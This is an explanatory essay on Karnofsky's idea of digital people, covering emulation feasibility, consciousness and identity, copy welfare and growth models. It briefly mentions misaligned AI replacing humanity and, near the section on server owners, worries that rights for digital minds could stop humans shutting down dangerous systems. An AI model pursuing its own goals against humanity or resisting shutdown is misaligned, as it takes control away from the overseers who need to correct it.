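# Holden Karnofsky on digital people: copied minds, explosive growth and lock-in

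## What a digital person is and how one might come to exist

Holden Karnofsky uses "digital person" to mean a being that exists as software, matters morally as a human does, and is at least as skilled and inventive as people today. He mostly discusses computer simulations of particular humans, living in simulated surroundings. No digital people exist yet. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, a July 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that a world full of them would be far stranger than the futures in most science fiction. He answered basic questions about digital people in a companion piece, the *Digital People FAQ*.

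Karnofsky came to the subject from philanthropy. He had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which he was co-heading when the posts appeared. He also sat on OpenAI's board for four years, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025. In January 2025 he began working full-time at the AI company Anthropic, as he recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He went there to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles the risks of more capable models. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and one of its founders, and he says he is not neutral about the company.

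Karnofsky's posts on digital people are one step in a longer argument, which he collected as *The Most Important Century*. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said he wrote the series because he and his colleagues were making very large decisions based on a belief that nobody had written down clearly in one place. The belief is roughly that AI systems may learn to do scientific research at some point this century. Research would then speed up so much that technologies that now look remote would arrive quickly, including digital people or something equally powerful. Humans as we know them would stop being the main force in events, and whatever replaced them would found stable civilisations across the galaxy that lasted billions of years. Digital people are one candidate to replace them, and misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues its own goals at humanity's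 expense, is another. Karnofsky chose digital people because they make a radically different future easy to picture, and he calls them the best example he can think of but surely not the only one.

### The definition and its edges

Karnofsky defines digital people almost in passing, towards the end of the FAQ. He says most of what he writes would apply to roughly any digital entity that has moral value and human rights, as non-digital people do, and can interact with its environment with at least as much skill and ingenuity as people today.

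A mind upload, a simulation of an actual human's brain, is one kind of digital person, but a digital person doesn't have to come from a brain scan. Karnofsky focuses on uploads because they are the easiest kind to imagine, and because he finds it easiest to argue that they are possible and would be conscious. He thinks it reasonably likely that digital people would be quite different from today's humans by the time anyone could make them, or soon after.

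Karnofsky uses a video game to explain what he means by simulating a person. Madden NFL 98 contains a crude version of the American football player Jerry Rice, who runs, catches and drops the ball more or less as the real Rice would. Later games did this better. Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine further improvement until the simulated Rice gives interviews, jokes with his virtual children and files his virtual taxes exactly as the real one would. At that point, he argues, the simulation has a mind that works just like Rice's. An ordinary company outside the game could hire such a person, since he could answer email from a simulated office, make video calls, or control a robot through its cameras and microphones.

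*The Matrix* gives a partly accurate picture of a digital person. Its heroes have bodies lying in tanks, and a machine feeds a virtual world into their brains, whereas a digital person needs no body. Karnofsky remarks that the film's villains, the "agents", come closer to the idea, since they are software and one of them copies himself extensively.

A very capable AI with no moral value is not a digital person either, however human it sounds. This makes the definition hard to apply, because nobody can tell from a system's skills alone whether it qualifies. In a footnote, Karnofsky considers a future with highly skilled AIs that have no consciousness or moral value, alongside digital beings that have experiences and moral value but few skills. No single entity there would meet both conditions. He says most of his claims would still hold, because one could treat a team of AIs and low-skilled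 beings as a "digital person".

This works well enough for the economic claims, since production needs only the skills. In the same FAQ, Karnofsky says that unconscious copies of humans would be about as useful as conscious ones. It works less well for questions about rights. In his sketch of a tolerable world, digital people work to pay for the servers that run them. They have bargaining power because the beings that feel also do the work. The low-skilled beings in the footnote have nothing to sell, so the AIs or their owners would decide how they lived, even if the two groups were called a team.

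### Copies, speeds and surroundings

Nearly all the consequences Karnofsky draws follow from the fact that a digital person is software. Anyone with access to the file could copy the person instantly and exactly. A digital person could run faster than a biological brain, perhaps by a factor of thousands or millions, or more slowly to save on computing costs. Copying and speed control together would allow temporary copies. A woman could copy herself to get a task done, and the copy could then retire to a pleasant virtual life at a slow, inexpensive speed. She could also make hundreds of copies to try different ways of learning a skill, keep the most successful one, and make many copies of that. Programmers would generate all the light and sound signals that reach a digital person, so whoever controls the software would decide what world the person experiences.

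He predicts five effects:

- Productivity: people who can copy themselves and run fast could produce economic growth without precedent.
- Social science: comparing copies who lived differently would teach far more about human behaviour than today's experiments do.
- Control of the environment: disease and violence could disappear from virtual life, or a controller could hold almost unlimited power over the inhabitants.
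- Space expansion: digital people could live wherever computers can run, which makes settling the galaxy much easier.
- Lock-in: a community could keep the same rulers or beliefs for an extremely long time, since its members need not die and its software could undo unwanted changes.

Digital immortality, the theme that popular culture favours, he calls "small potatoes" by comparison.

Much of this comes from *The Age of Em*, a book in which the economist Robin Hanson tries to predict in detail how a society of uploads, which he calls "ems" (short for emulations), would work. Karnofsky credits the book for the range of running speeds and the idea of slow retirement. He also takes from it the idea that a manager could speed up some teams on a project and slow down others so that every part is ready just in time. People could then carry out plans that are too fragile to work today.

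Karnofsky finds Hanson's book overly specific in many places and doubts that the world it describes will have much in common with a real world of digital people. Hanson's forecast is less secure than Karnofsky's own argument because its details about the uploads' society depend on many further guesses. Karnofsky relies on the fact that software can be copied and sped up, which holds true whatever society the uploads build.

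### From a brain to a program

Karnofsky would bet that someone could eventually make digital people, at least by uploading, as long as technology keeps advancing and humanity does not go extinct. In the FAQ he divides the work into four steps. Neuroscientists have to learn to observe and characterise the key details of what a human brain does, programmers have to write software that simulates those details, and someone has to run the software on a computer. Finally, the simulated person needs a virtual body and surroundings, which could be quite simple, since a person who could talk, read and type could already do a lot.

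Karnofsky guesses that the neuroscience is the hard part and that the computers of 2021 could already run a digital person. For the hardware, he relies on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy. In 2021, a computer costing about $10,000 could perform 10^14 operations per second. Carlsmith's best guess was that reproducing the input-output behaviour of a human brain would take 10^15 operations per second, or ten such computers. His high estimate was 10^22, which would cost about $1 trillion at the same price.

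The high estimate is ten million times the best guess, mostly because of ignorance about the brain. Nobody can say how much computing a simulation needs without first knowing which details of the brain it has to include, and that is a question for neuroscience. The figures also cover only what is needed to match a brain's inputs and outputs, which Karnofsky concedes might not be enough for consciousness. He guesses that it would be, and adds that the effects on productivity and social science do not depend on whether digital people are conscious.

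Brain mapping has advanced since he wrote, though on brains much smaller than a human's. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published in *Nature* a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned that diagram into a computer model in which every neuron follows one simple firing rule, and they used it to correctly identify neurons that a fly needs to start feeding when it tastes sugar. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. It covers more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections, and includes recordings of activity in roughly 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos.

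The fly model is encouraging for Karnofsky because it made useful predictions from little more than wiring. But it reproduced only a few reflexes, which is far less than reproducing an individual, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The complexity of those neurons may be a bigger problem than their number. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose work Robert Long discusses in *Digital people*, stresses that neurons are living cells and not just switches. Blood flow affects them, small molecules diffuse among them, and gene regulation inside them changes how they act. Godfrey-Smith allows that a system built from scratch might model all this. If it must, the list of "key details" grows long and Carlsmith's best guess of the computing power needed is probably too low.

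### Why the timing depends on AI

Karnofsky wrote that neuroscience did not seem anywhere near the understanding that uploading requires, and that he knew of no good way to forecast when it would get there. He thought digital people might still come within a few decades because advanced AI might do the science, so his dates for digital people depend on his dates for AI.

In 2021 Karnofsky estimated a more than 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060, and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. By transformative AI he mainly meant what he called PASTA, AI that automates scientific and technological advancement. For these estimates he relied most on "biological anchors", a method his colleague Ajeya Cotra devised. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI, and then estimated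 when developers would be able to afford it.

The forecast now looks about twenty years too late. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), traces most of the error to one estimate, of how fast better algorithms make training more efficient. Cotra had estimated about 30% a year, relying on one paper about image recognition, and acknowledged that she had spent little time on the question. The true rate was nearer 200%. With hardware, spending and algorithms combined, AI developers' effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the forecast. A later version of the model, rerun with the measured figures, predicts human-level AI in 2030.

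Forecasters still disagree, but their dates are now much earlier. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than even odds that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil puts the odds at around 20%. Even so, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, twenty years before the date by which Karnofsky gave even odds of an arguably easier milestone.

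Karnofsky's own recent statements are more about the speed of AI progress than about dates. In the July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave 50/50 odds that once AIs match human AI researchers mind for mind, the next six to twelve months would bring at least as much AI progress as several earlier years had. In February 2026 he reported, without giving a forecast of his own, that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of AI crossing two of the company's highest capability thresholds within two years, one of them for AI research.

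Karnofsky has become rather reticent about digital people. When an interviewer pointed out that he had left mind uploading off his list of AI's benefits, he said he might have "flinched away from it" because it could be so good and so bad. He still thought many of AI's benefits might come from "really wild stuff like that".

### Why would anyone make digital people?

Long argues that if AI has to come first, then by the time anyone can simulate a human, AI will already be good enough to have driven the research that made the simulation possible. Such an AI can surely answer the phone and write emails too. A simulated human may need a great deal of computing, particularly if the simulation must include glial cells and neurotransmitters to be conscious at all. Other kinds of AI would not need this, so Long expects them to do most economically valuable work more efficiently. They would also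 be less likely to be conscious, and if they were not conscious, they would not count as digital people. He grants that people might still make some simulated humans for immortality or social science. He calls the whole argument free-form speculation and says he has not checked what Karnofsky or Hanson would reply.

Karnofsky's earlier writing contains a reply. He never tied digital people to brain simulation, so if some of Long's efficient AIs turn out to have moral value, they are digital people by the FAQ's definition, not competitors to them. Karnofsky also wrote that any technology that allowed extreme control over our experiences and the duplication of human minds would have similar consequences. Read strictly, this excludes inhuman AIs, because they don't duplicate a human mind. But for economic growth, it hardly matters whether the copied mind is human, as long as it can do the work.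 In 2025 he gave a similar description of the point at which AI becomes very dangerous, which is when AIs are about as good as humans mind for mind, but cheaper, faster and able to copy each other.

Long's objection is a bigger problem for Karnofsky's account of who will live in this future. In the 2021 posts, the economy and the population explode together because every new copy that joins the workforce is also a person. If unconscious AIs do the work, the economy can grow a thousandfold without adding anyone who can enjoy it. Digital people would then exist only in the numbers that somebody wanted and was willing to pay for. There might still be a great many of them, but economic competition would no longer be the reason to expect that.

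## Whether digital people would be conscious, and what others could do to them

Karnofsky believes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a human would be conscious to the same degree as the human, and for the same reasons. In the *Digital People FAQ*, he imagines a simulated person who touches a virtual stove. The program receives signals that correspond to a burning hand and sends back signals that pull the hand away and make the mouth cry "Ow!" If the simulated person feels the burn, whoever runs the program is hurting them. Karnofsky says a full answer to whether digital people would be conscious is outside the scope of his piece, but he supports his view with two thought experiments.

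### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

The first comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who named it "fading qualia". Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. With its steps spelled out, the argument is:

1. An electrical device could take the place of one neuron in Karnofsky's brain, receiving the same inputs and sending exactly the same outputs.
2. Someone could do this to every neuron in turn without ever changing how he behaves.
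3. If his experience dimmed along the way, he could not notice, because noticing might lead him to say so, and that would be a change in behaviour.
4. It is hard to believe that a person's experience could drain away without his being able to notice.
5. So he would still be conscious when his brain consisted only of devices. He would also be conscious if someone took the devices out of his head and fed them the same signals directly, which would make him a simulation on a computer.

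Karnofsky passes quickly over the fourth step. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends it by imagining a man, Joe, who is halfway through having his neurons replaced with silicon. At a basketball game, Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. Joe is rational and attentive, yet wrong about everything he feels, and Chalmers sees little reason to think minds ever work like that. The alternative is that all experience vanishes when one particular neuron is replaced, which would be a jump unlike anything else in the laws of nature. Chalmers does not call this a proof, but he says it shows that denying consciousness to the silicon brain has more implausible consequences than one might have expected.

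Godfrey-Smith rejects the first step, arguing in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that a silicon part could not take over everything a living neuron does, and that the person's internal workings and behavior would both change as the replacement went on. A neuron that receives the same stimulus twice responds differently the second time because its own activity has changed it. Brains use this to adapt, whereas engineers design chips to change as little as possible. Godfrey-Smith does not object to functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on what it does, not what it is made of. But he thinks the fine details of what a brain does matter more than functionalists usually suppose, and that ordinary computer hardware can't reproduce them.

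Chalmers says that if glial cells matter, devices can replace them as well. He also argues that a device need not match its neuron perfectly. Because neurons are noisy, it only has to do something the neuron might have done. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, replies that small differences compound, since each one affects what the system does next.

Godfrey-Smith is probably right that no exact duplicate is possible, but Chalmers's argument may not need one. If Joe answers a few milliseconds late and lifts his arm a millimetre too high, he still praises the red uniforms while seeing pale pink, which was the hard part to believe. Godfrey-Smith avoids this problem only if the differences grow until Joe's reports about his experience change too, and nobody knows whether they would. He concedes that a computer might still reproduce everything that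 matters much. His objection removes one reason to think digital people would be conscious, but it doesn't show that they wouldn't be.

Godfrey-Smith also makes a positive case, starting from the slow electrical rhythms that spread across whole brains. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed fruit flies two objects that flickered at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object, but when the researchers stimulated a reward circuit to make the smaller one attractive, the flies' brain rhythms synchronized with its flicker. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that such rhythms, combined with the connections between cells, are pivotal to felt experience. The experiment is good evidence about attention in flies, but the inference from attention to experience is his own. The philosopher Ned Block asked him why flickering electric lights don't have obvious effects on our experience if these rhythms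 matter so much, and Godfrey-Smith had no answer ready.

### A simulation instead of a replacement

Long points out in *Digital people* that Karnofsky is mostly talking about simulations, not replacement parts for a brain. A program could simulate the blood, the glial cells and the diffusing molecules in as much detail as turned out to matter. No silicon device would have to fit into a living brain, so the objection about replacement parts would not apply. But Long sees no series of small steps from a brain to such a program, so the first argument, which depends on asking at which step the experience faded, can no longer be made.

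Godfrey-Smith has an answer to simulations too. He says an artificial system would have to have the relevant properties itself and not just model them. Chalmers gives a helpful comparison in *Mind Uploading* (2014): a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer. He thinks consciousness is like the computer, because it depends only on how a system is organised. His main support for this, however, is the neuron-replacement argument. Long therefore relies on Karnofsky's second argument, which he calls "parity of reasoning":

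1. A perfect copy of Karnofsky would insist that he was conscious, and would go on insisting after learning that he was software.
2. The copy would reach this belief by the same reasoning as Karnofsky, and from the same facts.
3. Karnofsky says he is conscious because of the patterns of information processing in his brain. The material plays no part.
4. So Karnofsky has no rational ground for trusting his own belief and rejecting his copy's.

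Long thinks this argument succeeds. But Karnofsky admits in the same FAQ that if digital people were not conscious, they would still believe that they were. The copy would insist he was conscious in either case, so his insistence isn't evidence either way. The argument then depends on the third premise, which a critic can reject by saying that an experience causes Karnofsky's words, while a calculation about an experience causes the copy's. Karnofsky can reply that if brain tissue added experience without affecting anything we think or say, our own talk of experience would have nothing to do with having it. This is awkward for anyone who thinks the material matters in itself, but less so for Godfrey-Smith, who thinks the biology changes what the brain does.

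How a copy is made also affects what we can infer from its behaviour. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) compares some AI systems to the viceroy butterfly, whose wings look like those of the toxic monarch. A bird that knows about viceroys can't infer from the pattern that a butterfly is toxic. Similarly, if engineers build a system to produce human-sounding text because of how people respond to it, its claims to be conscious are poor evidence that it is, though they don't show that it isn't. This doubt wouldn't apply to an upload, because its makers would copy the mechanism that produces speech. It might apply to Karnofsky's simulated Jerry Rice, because game designers who worked only on his outward behaviour would be making something much closer to a viceroy.

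Such talk can be weak evidence of consciousness, since today's language models produce it readily. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude, left to talk with no task, discuss their own consciousness in 90 to 100% of runs, according to *The State of AI Consciousness Research*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. The overview also describes a study that traced a model's reports about itself to a particular internal mechanism, which is better evidence than talk alone. But the researchers claim only "access consciousness", which means roughly that information is available for reasoning and report, and take no position on whether the model feels anything.

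### Where expert opinion stands

Karnofsky expected his view to be common among philosophers of mind. He cited the 2009 PhilPapers survey, in which 56.5% of philosophers endorsed physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical. He expected the vast majority of these physicalists to accept that a detailed simulation would be conscious, but this was a guess, since physicalism is not directly a view about simulations. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the 2020 survey, which covered a broader group of philosophers and asked more directly relevant questions.

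| Question in the 2020 survey | Accept or lean towards | Opposite view |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | 51.9% | 32.1% |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | 39.2% | 26.8% |
| Does a person survive if a digital emulation replaces the brain? | 27.5% | 54.2% |
| Does a person survive a teletransporter that uses new matter? | 35.2% | 40.1% |

Only 33.0% favoured functionalism about consciousness, far fewer than favoured physicalism. Another 13.3% favoured identity theory, which equates experiences with physical states of the brain. Identity theorists are physicalists, but they have no obvious reason to agree with Karnofsky. The answers on uploading look worse for him than they are, because the question was about survival rather than consciousness. A philosopher can believe that an upload is conscious but is a different person from the original. Two in five said the teletransporter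 kills, even though it would produce a living, flesh-and-blood body.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about brain simulations. The median estimate of the chance that such simulations could in principle have experiences was 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously. In a less selected group, surveyed at a consciousness conference in 2018–2019, two-thirds thought that present or future machines could be conscious, as Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues note in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025).

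Theorists remain divided over whether a digital mind could be conscious. Schwitzgebel cites a 2023 study by a team that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which found no obvious technical barrier to conscious AI on a wide range of mainstream theories. The forum post *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes an opposing argument, which is that a computation stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between its steps, while a living brain must resist decay at every moment and experience itself seems to flow. If this is right, it counts against consciousness in every digital person, at any speed. But a copy whose surroundings slowed down along with it would notice nothing, so anyone defending the argument has to explain why the flow of physical time matters to experience when the copy can't detect it. Schwitzgebel concludes that nobody knows whether such systems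 would be conscious, and that people will have built thousands or millions of disputed cases before anybody does.

### If digital people felt nothing

Much of Karnofsky's argument would hold even if digital people were not conscious, since the effects on productivity and social science don't depend on consciousness. Unconscious copies might want to settle the galaxy and preserve their values there, and with their numbers and speed they would decide what life was like for biological humans. Karnofsky accepts that the moral stakes would be lower, because a vast population of virtual lives would contain no happiness or suffering, but he says the stakes would still be quite high.

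Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes a woman named Alice who becomes digital after a clinic slices up her brain to scan it. Her friends later follow her for jobs, for fun or to be with their families, until nearly everyone has gone digital. When someone asks Alice whether she has experiences, she says that she seems to be the same as she was, but she would say this even if she were unconscious. If the biological view of consciousness is right, the people in this story have replaced themselves with beings that feel nothing, and none of them can find out. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends with partly digital brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that those friends are conscious. People could therefore come to accept digital consciousness out of habit, long before the evidence settles whether it exists.

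### Is the copy you?

Even if Alice is conscious, she might not be the same person who walked into the clinic. Karnofsky's answer to whether she is the same person is "Sort of, but it doesn't really matter much", because digital people would change the world just as radically either way. Alice says she fears death because nobody like her would be left, her plans would come to nothing and her friends would lose her, none of which has happened.

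Chalmers finds the question harder. Suppose a scan creates a digital copy, DigiDave, but leaves the original, BioDave, alive. BioDave naturally seems to be Dave and to keep his possessions and friends. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave lives, it is odd that destroying BioDave should turn DigiDave into Dave. Some philosophers accept this and say that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Chalmers leans towards thinking that he would survive as a digital copy if his brain were destroyed, but he would hesitate to let anyone try it.

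Karnofsky may be right that the scale of the change doesn't depend on this, but it does affect what copies will agree to. In his second sketch, someone orders a temporary copy of themselves to write half a report, goes to bed, and wakes in a hotel room as the copy. The original suggests that the copy do the work, have a good dinner and go to sleep for the last time, which is supposedly no worse than losing a day's memories. The copy thinks this might be dying. It can instead retire to a slower community after doing the work, or keep living at full speed. If it chooses full speed, neither of them is allowed to make a temporary copy again.

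### Experiments on oneself

Copying would also change social science. Karnofsky's example is testing whether meditation helps people. Researchers today can compare people who meditate with people who don't, but the two groups differ in many other ways. They can also assign people to meditate at random, but this takes many participants and, he says, almost always gives ambiguous results. A digital person could make a copy who meditated for several years, perhaps at high speed. If the copy liked the results, the original could take up meditation too, and make all her later copies from someone who had benefited.

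A randomized trial measures the average effect on a group. If meditation calms half the participants and makes the other half more anxious by the same amount, the average effect is zero. No participant learns which half she is in, because she never sees how her life would have gone in the other group. A digital person could be copied, so that one copy meditates and the other doesn't. One pair would not be enough, because even two copies who never meditated would come to differ as different things happened to them. She would need several copies in each group to tell the effect of meditation from luck. The result would describe only her, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many others to learn about people in general.

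This works only if the copy cooperates. A copy who resents the task is unlikely to meditate well, and forcing her to spend years on it would be seriously wrong. Karnofsky suggests that she might share the goal, accept a pleasant retirement in return, or see herself and the original as one person. The original could also examine her own feelings beforehand, since the copy would start with the same state of mind. But the copy in the hotel room also started with the original's state of mind and still objected on waking. The original therefore can't consent on the copy's behalf, and the copy has to be free to refuse after she wakes.

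Karnofsky also imagines paying New Yorkers to make copies who move to Chicago. Any copy who regretted the move could replace itself with another copy of the New York version. Whether the first copy would survive this depends on the question about identity that he sets aside. In another experiment, copies of a person would hear the same argument from speakers of different apparent races and genders, to find out how biased that person was. He notes that people might have to do this even if they didn't want to, because others could ask to see the results.

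### Whoever owns the server

A digital person could be free of hunger, disease and pain. Violence could be impossible, because the software would never transmit the signals of a punch or a gunshot. The only remaining material need would be computing power, which would give the supplier leverage over the person. Karnofsky asks what would happen if the owner of a server could run anything on it, including copies of anyone. People might experiment on copies, force them to work, or irreversibly publish them so that anyone with a server could make and abuse more.

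Hanson doubts that most uploads would be slaves, because threats of pain seem to motivate people only in routine, physical work. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a 2016 exchange with him on Econlib, replied that this research is about workers who are free to quit. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and built the bomb quickly under threat of death. Caplan adds that slave owners often wasted punishments because they didn't know how much a slave could do, whereas the owner of many copies of one worker would know this very well. The Soviet bomb is only one case, and fear was surely not the scientists' only motive. Still, Caplan gives a good reason not to rely on owners' self-interest to protect uploads, especially as an owner could restore a broken worker from a saved file.

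Karnofsky's less frightening scenario depends on "prescient regulation", under which digital people are legally people and not property. He sketches these protections:

- A prepaid contract keeps each new digital person running for as long as they want, up to at least 100 years from their original's birth.
- They learn that they are digital and how to contact key people. At first, only adults can make digital copies of themselves.
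- Their first environment contains no violence or inflicted suffering, and they start with food, water and some money.
- The server owner can't significantly change their surroundings without their consent, and must stop running anyone who asks to stop existing.
- Anyone who copies themselves must give the copy similar guarantees. The copy has its own rights and owes its creator nothing.

The last rule would let the meditating copy leave. After the contract ends, though, the owner may stop running a person, so staying alive depends on being able to pay. The rules would also be hard to enforce. Someone running at a thousand times normal speed lives through almost three years in a day, so an inspector who arrived the next morning could be years too late. An owner who had programmed the surroundings to reset might also have left no witnesses.

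People already disagree about whether to protect software. Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models from November 2026, although their moral status is highly uncertain, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, calls protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks it will make models very hard to control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026).

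Bengio has a related worry that legal rights might prevent humans from shutting down dangerous systems, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*. Karnofsky's contracts would have this effect, since they exist to stop an owner from switching a person off. For digital people, there may be a compromise in which a court could pause a dangerous one and keep the file. This would stop the person from acting but would not end their life.

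## Whether copying minds would make the economy explode

Karnofsky's argument about growth depends on copying people, but the copies don't have to be digital. He introduces it in *The Duplicator* with a machine from the comic *Calvin and Hobbes* that turns one Calvin into two identical Calvins. In Karnofsky's version, the machine can make any number of copies, at some cost for each. A copy starts with everything the original knows, so nobody has to raise or train it.

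Copying would help at once, because so much work depends on a few people who have too little time. Copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could work at every level of the company. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna could try the experiments she never gets round to, while others took up physics or computer science. But Karnofsky expects the largest effect to come from a loop:

1. People have ideas that raise productivity.
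2. Higher productivity raises output.
3. The extra output pays for more people.
4. More people have more ideas, so the next round goes faster.

With all four steps in place, the percentage rate of growth itself rises. Growth models often leave out the third step because it no longer describes the world. For most of history, more food meant more children. Then people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. The Duplicator would bring the third step back, because copying a person takes none of the years and effort of raising a child. Over the past century, the world economy has doubled every few decades. Karnofsky thinks the Duplicator could make it double every year or even every month until it ran into physical limits.

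Digital people would strengthen the loop, because they could also run fast and make temporary copies for a single project. They would lack bodies, however, and might be poor substitutes for plumbers or nurses. Karnofsky thinks this matters little, because the loop only requires digital people to produce more computers to run more digital people. They could design the computers themselves and direct robots to mine the metal, run the factories and make solar panels for energy. His argument therefore depends on robots that can run this one long supply chain with very little human help, and nobody has built such robots yet.

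### A toy economy

In a footnote, Karnofsky gives a numerical example of the loop. A hundred people each produce one unit of resources a year. Every 10 units buy one new copy, and the ideas of a hundred people raise productivity by 5%. He leaves the later years to a spreadsheet, so the figures here are a reconstruction that assumes ideas scale with population, so that 110 people raise productivity by 5.5%.

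| Year | People | Output per person | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | |
| 2 | 110 | 1.05 | 115.5 | 15.5% |
| 3 | 122 | 1.11 | 134.6 | 16.6% |
| 4 | 135 | 1.18 | 158.7 | 17.8% |
| 10 | 302 | 2.01 | 607 | 32.9% |
| 16 | 1,728 | 9.14 | 15,793 | 146% |

In year ten, growth passes 30%, the threshold for explosive growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). If nobody could make copies, output would grow by 5% every year and reach only 155 in year ten. Karnofsky's wording could also mean that ideas add 5% a year however many people there are. On that reading, growth would still accelerate, because more productive workers can afford more copies, but it wouldn't reach 30% until year twenty.

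The example leaves out two things that could slow the loop. It has no fixed inputs, such as land, so crowding does not hurt the economy, and new ideas in it never get harder to find.

### Harder ideas and fixed inputs

Ideas seem to get harder to find. Tom Davidson noted in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky relies on, that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years while income per head has grown only at a constant rate. One critic told Karnofsky that new insights per person had fallen so fast that even digital people might not be enough to cause explosive growth. Karnofsky replied that the growth models he uses already include this decline, and that the objection needs to be backed by numbers.

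A simple model supplies some. Let A be productivity and L the number of people, including copies. Productivity grows faster when more people look for ideas and more slowly as the easy ideas run out:

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ measures how much extra people help, and β how quickly ideas get harder. Now let γ be the share of fixed inputs in production. Output per head is then proportional to A × L^(−γ), because each newcomer leaves everyone with less land. If people go on making copies until output per head falls to the cost of a copy, L is proportional to A^(1/γ). Putting this into the first formula gives:

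growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ/γ − β)

So growth accelerates only if λ/γ is greater than β.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3. Each time productivity doubles, ideas become eight times as hard to find. If γ is 0.1, the same doubling supports 1,024 times as many people, so productivity grows 128 times as fast. If γ is 0.5, it supports only four times as many people, so productivity grows half as fast. With these values of λ and β, growth accelerates when γ is below one third and slows when it is above.

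A β of 3 is realistic. Erdil and Besiroglu use a study of the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies a β of about 3.1 if λ is 1. For growth to accelerate, the share of fixed inputs must then be below about 0.32. Erdil and Besiroglu think it is well below that today, because labour and capital seem to account for much more than the remaining 0.68. This is fairly good evidence that growth would at least begin to accelerate. But γ needn't stay constant. If copies made labour abundant while land and energy stayed scarce, they could come to matter much more, and the acceleration might stop.

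Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that built-up land could expand about a hundredfold. A hundredfold expansion is fewer than seven doublings, so if output needed land in the same proportion as now, an economy that doubled every month would run out of land within seven months. An economy of digital people might grow much more, since they need computers more than space. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that Earth could physically support enough computing for 10^17 virtual workers, roughly ten million times today's population.

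Karnofsky accepts that growth has limits. If the economy kept accelerating as it has in the past, it would become infinite within about a century, which he says can't happen. According to the Cold Takes series, even today's growth rate can't last another 10,000 years, because the galaxy doesn't contain enough atoms to sustain it. These limits determine how long an explosion could last, but they leave room for a very large one.

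In the model above, total output explodes but the typical copy gets no richer, because people keep making copies until each one earns only enough to cover its own cost. Karnofsky mentions a milder possibility, an end to scarcity, as well as a "dystopian race" in which people copy themselves to take over the population.

### Work that copies can't speed up

In October 2021 Karnofsky published *Weak point in "most important century"*, about what he then saw as the weakest part of his series. An AI might automate 99% of what scientific progress requires, but a bottleneck in the last 1% could still limit the pace of progress. For example, the AI might design experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but have to wait for a regulator. Karnofsky agrees that his conclusions require extreme automation, but says it need only cover a few activities, and that making better computers, solar panels,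 mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough. He admits he hasn't shown convincingly that even these could avoid bottlenecks.

The objection is less serious for digital people than for AI. A simulated Doudna could do any mental work the real one can, so no intellectual task would require a biological human, though she would still have to wait for cells to grow.

The economist Matt Clancy presses the objection in *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu. He uses a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which an invention requires completing every one of many tasks. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced workers move to the other half, research goes twice as fast, but no faster, however quick the machines are. If machines take over another 1% of tasks every year while research gets 1% harder, growth stays constant,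 which is roughly what happened in the twentieth century. Growth explodes only if automation speeds up greatly or covers every task.

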